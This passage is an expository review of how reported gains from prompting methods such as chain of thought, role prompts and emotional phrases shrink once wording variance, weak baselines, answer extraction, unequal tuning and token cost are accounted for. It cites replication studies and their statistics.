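Paraphrasing comes closest to rewording a prompting method, and it did little harm to most of the models' performance. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made clumsy questions clearer, so people who rephrase a prompt by hand could see larger drops in performance.

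Romanou and colleagues also attribute about half of the variance in most open-weight models' answers, and more than a quarter for the commercial models, to the changes in the prompt. They ran each variant once, so these shares include run-to-run variance and are upper limits on the prompt's effect. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates the two sources of variance by sampling the same wording twice. In nearly every setting, two answers were more likely to differ in correctness when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same one. Repeated greedy runs of one wording differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

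By contrast, Messing attributes only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU to prompts. That figure is a share of the uncertainty in a score averaged over four wordings. Romanou and colleagues also count changes in individual answers that cancel out in the score, as when a new wording turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones. With only one wording, Messing's prompt terms would be four times as large, or about 10% of the new total.

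Messing's four wordings scored between 83.9% and 85.3%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Even with a spread this small, a comparison using one wording of each method would have a standard error of at least 1 point, so a gain of less than 2 points could easily be due to wording alone.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended answers. They gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle and collected 100 replies to each. They counted the ideas and used a program to score their originality.

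| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Repeated replies | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Most of the remaining variance in originality (12.1%) came from prompts that suited some models better than others. The 36.4% combines the effects of method and wording. Five of the ten prompts used distinct strategies, such as a creative persona or step-by-step reasoning, while four were minor variations on the plain instruction. Each strategy had only one wording, so Haase and colleagues could not separate the effect of using a persona from the effect of its wording. They also tested only one object, so the same prompts may not work for another.

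### Repeating the tests

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, re-tested several well-known techniques on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 models. They chose 150 error-free questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks and ran every prompt at temperature 0. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, most techniques made almost no difference:

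| Addition to the prompt | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 0% | 0.80 |
| An expert role | +1% | 0.21 |
| An emotional sentence | +1% | 0.74 |
| A biography of a highly educated user | −1% | 0.20 |

Kojima and colleagues introduced the step-by-step phrase in 2022 and reported an average improvement of about 36%. The re-test has 4,500 answers per condition, which is enough to rule out an average gain near that size on these models and questions.

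The results for individual models and benchmarks are much weaker evidence. Vaugrante and colleagues used chi-square tests, which do not account for the pairing by question. With 150 questions, the standard error of a difference between two scores was about 5 points, so a gain had to exceed roughly 10 points to be significant. The step-by-step phrase raised Llama 3 70B's score on CommonsenseQA by 8.7 points (p = 0.14) and lowered it on StrategyQA by 11.3 points (p < 0.05). Among 30 combinations of model and benchmark, one or two p-values below 0.05 would occur by chance.

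The emotional prompts show how one favourable wording can come to represent a method. The original paper tried 11 emotional sentences, including "This is very important to my career", and advertised a relative improvement of 115%, which came from the best-performing sentence. Vaugrante and colleagues calculated from the paper's own results that the average improvement over all the sentences was 4.4% on BIG-Bench tasks and 2.6% over all benchmarks. Their re-test picked a sentence at random for each question, which averages over wordings without extra model calls.

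In the first of the Wharton School's Prompting Science Reports, from March 2025, Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each GPQA Diamond question 100 times and compared the prompt wordings with paired permutation tests. When a question counted as correct only if all 100 answers were right, prescribing an answer format raised GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points, with an interval from 4.0 to 13.6. When 51 right answers were enough, the interval for the difference ran from −4.5 to 7.6.

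Politeness had no consistent effect. Under the at-least-51 rule, "Please answer" beat "I order you to answer" by 6.6 points on GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.006) but trailed it by 4.0 points on GPT-4o (p = 0.065). The comparison table reports 36 uncorrected tests, 12 of them significant at the 0.05 level. Holm's method would leave five, all favouring the prescribed format under the stricter scoring rules, so the politeness result on GPT-4o-mini would no longer be significant.

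The large differences on individual questions are harder to dismiss. Of the 20 that the researchers list for GPT-4o, 17 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 198 questions, if the 100 replies to each question were independent. Politeness changes which questions GPT-4o gets right more than how many it gets right, so φ² is large and τ² is small in the nested design.

### Why do measured gains shrink?

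One explanation is that many models now reason without being told to. In the re-test by Vaugrante and colleagues, the baseline prompt allowed free-form answers, and GPT-4o wrote 531 characters on average. Adding "Let's think step by step" increased this to 931 but hardly changed the accuracy. The re-test therefore measured the effect of the phrase and can't show how much written reasoning itself affects accuracy.

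Ariel and colleagues measured the difference directly in November 2026. Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of their 36 models, gained 2.7 points from chain of thought on MATH-500 when they merely requested a direct answer (interval 1.5 to 3.9). When they enforced one by starting the reply themselves, the gain was 16.0 points (12.5 to 19.5). Asked for the answer alone, the model had replied at length to 79% of the questions. If long replies are about as accurate as chain-of-thought replies, only the other 21% leave room for a gain:

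expected gain over requested answers = (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 = 3.4 points

This is close to the measured 2.7. The correction worked less well on GSM8K and failed on HotpotQA, where a long reply is often just a long name. Starting a model's answer for it can also harm some models in ways unrelated to reasoning, so the 16.0 points may not reflect reasoning alone either.

The wording of the request for only the final answer matters for the same reason. The team tried four wordings. On GSM8K, switching between them changed which model gained more in 13% of model pairs, compared with 1% when the team enforced the direct answer.

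Examples can have a similar effect. Showing the models five GSM8K questions with only their final answers lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the models were free to write at length, and raised it by 2.9 points when they were not. The examples reduced the share of long replies from 44% to 4%, so they seem to have led the models to stop reasoning.

Gains can also shrink because of a ceiling effect, where the baseline is already so accurate that little room for improvement remains. A method that removes a third of all errors gains 13 points when the baseline is 60% accurate but only 1.7 points when it is 95% accurate. Comparing the share of errors removed helps to separate a ceiling effect from a real decline, and testing on harder questions helps more. On MATH-500, Ariel and colleagues found larger gains over enforced direct answers for models whose direct answers were more accurate, the opposite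 of what a ceiling effect would produce.

Some published gains were large because the baseline was weak. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. They compared the usual baseline, worked examples from the dataset, with giving the model only the question and with adding "Let's think step by step". For the worked examples, the table shows the best of several versions:

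| Model | Worked examples | Question only | Step-by-step phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 74.2% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.6% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

A new method that scored 84% with Mathstral would beat prompting with worked examples by 10 points but fall 2 points short of prompting with a five-word phrase. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that worked examples distract a model trained for reasoning by making it imitate their style and format.

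Answer extraction can distort the baseline even more. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the number after a "####" marker, and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked for the final number. The model had usually solved the problem but left out the marker. A new method tested with better extraction than the baseline would get credit for an improvement that came from the scoring.

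### Equal tuning and equal cost

Researchers usually put more work into the method they are proposing. Testing on held-out questions does not remove this advantage, since the best of several wordings tends to be truly better than a single one. Suppose the ten scores in the first table are exact. The next table shows the average score of the best wording when a researcher tries one, two, three or all five wordings of each method:

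| Wordings tried per method | Best of A | Best of B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 72.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 71.4 | 73.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 72.1 | 74.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 2.0 |

When the researcher tries the same number of wordings for each method, B's gain over A stays close to 2 points. If the researcher tries five wordings of B and only one of A, the gain rises to 4.8 points on average. With five wordings of A and one of B, A scores 0.6 points higher than B.

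To put equal effort into tuning both methods, the researcher can fix the number of wordings in advance, generate them in the same way for each method, and choose one using the same development questions and selection rule before the held-out test. Worked examples and answer extraction need the same treatment. A single round of tuning gives only one random outcome, so a claim about tuned methods needs several independent rounds. The analysis then uses the variation between rounds instead of the variation between wordings.

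Accounting for token use can also reverse a result. In one example from Ariel and colleagues, a model answered a question in 12 tokens when made to answer directly and in 218 with chain of thought. A fair comparison would give both methods the same total number of tokens, so the one with shorter answers could use the tokens it saves.

On a hypothetical benchmark of yes-or-no questions, direct replies average 100 tokens and are 68% accurate, while chain-of-thought replies average 500 tokens and are 72% accurate. A researcher can therefore collect five direct replies with the tokens needed for one chain-of-thought reply, and take a majority vote. If the direct prompt has an 80% chance of being right on 70% of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, the vote is right 94% of the time on the first group and 32% on the second. Its overall accuracy is 75.5%, so direct prompting with a majority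 vote is more accurate than a single chain-of-thought reply when both use the same number of tokens.

But if the model gave the same direct answer all five times it was asked each question, the vote would stay at 68% and chain of thought would score higher. Single-reply scores therefore can't show which method is better at equal cost, and researchers have to run that comparison, ideally at several budgets. The cost should include worked examples in the prompt and any hidden reasoning, at the prices the user pays.

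### Gains that held up

Some gains survive. In tests by Pushkin and colleagues, adding the step-by-step phrase to the question raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K by 14.1 points, far more than chance could explain on 1,319 questions. Mathstral and Qwen2.5 gained 2.3 points each. Wang's rule of thumb puts the standard errors of those two gains at about 1 point, so the gains are probably real but small. Mathstral and Qwen2.5 had less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain their smaller gains, since the phrase removed 43% of Llama's errors but only 14% of Mathstral's and 20% of Qwen's.

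Chain of thought also helped a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. When Romanou and colleagues tested the model on six benchmarks, chain of thought corrected 2.4 wrong answers for every one it introduced. It did little to reduce the effect of typos and similar changes, which lowered accuracy by 2.4 points with chain of thought and 2.8 points without.

Ariel and colleagues found that the gains from chain of thought were stable across their 24 templates. Between 95% and 99% of the variation in gains between models came from lasting differences between the models rather than the choice of template. They repeated the experiment on six larger models with up to 675 billion parameters, and the gains over enforced direct answers fell within the range of the original 29 models in 22 of 24 cases.

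A simpler technique, Re-Reading, repeats the question before the model answers. Vaugrante and colleagues found significant improvements on both Llama 3 models, with p-values of about 0.0003 and 0.00001. Both results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction across every technique and model in the study. They found no significant gain on GPT-3.5, one of the models on which the original paper reported success. But the re-test could easily have missed a gain there. The original gain on GPT models averaged only 2.7 points, and an unpaired test on 750 questions has a standard error of about 2 points.
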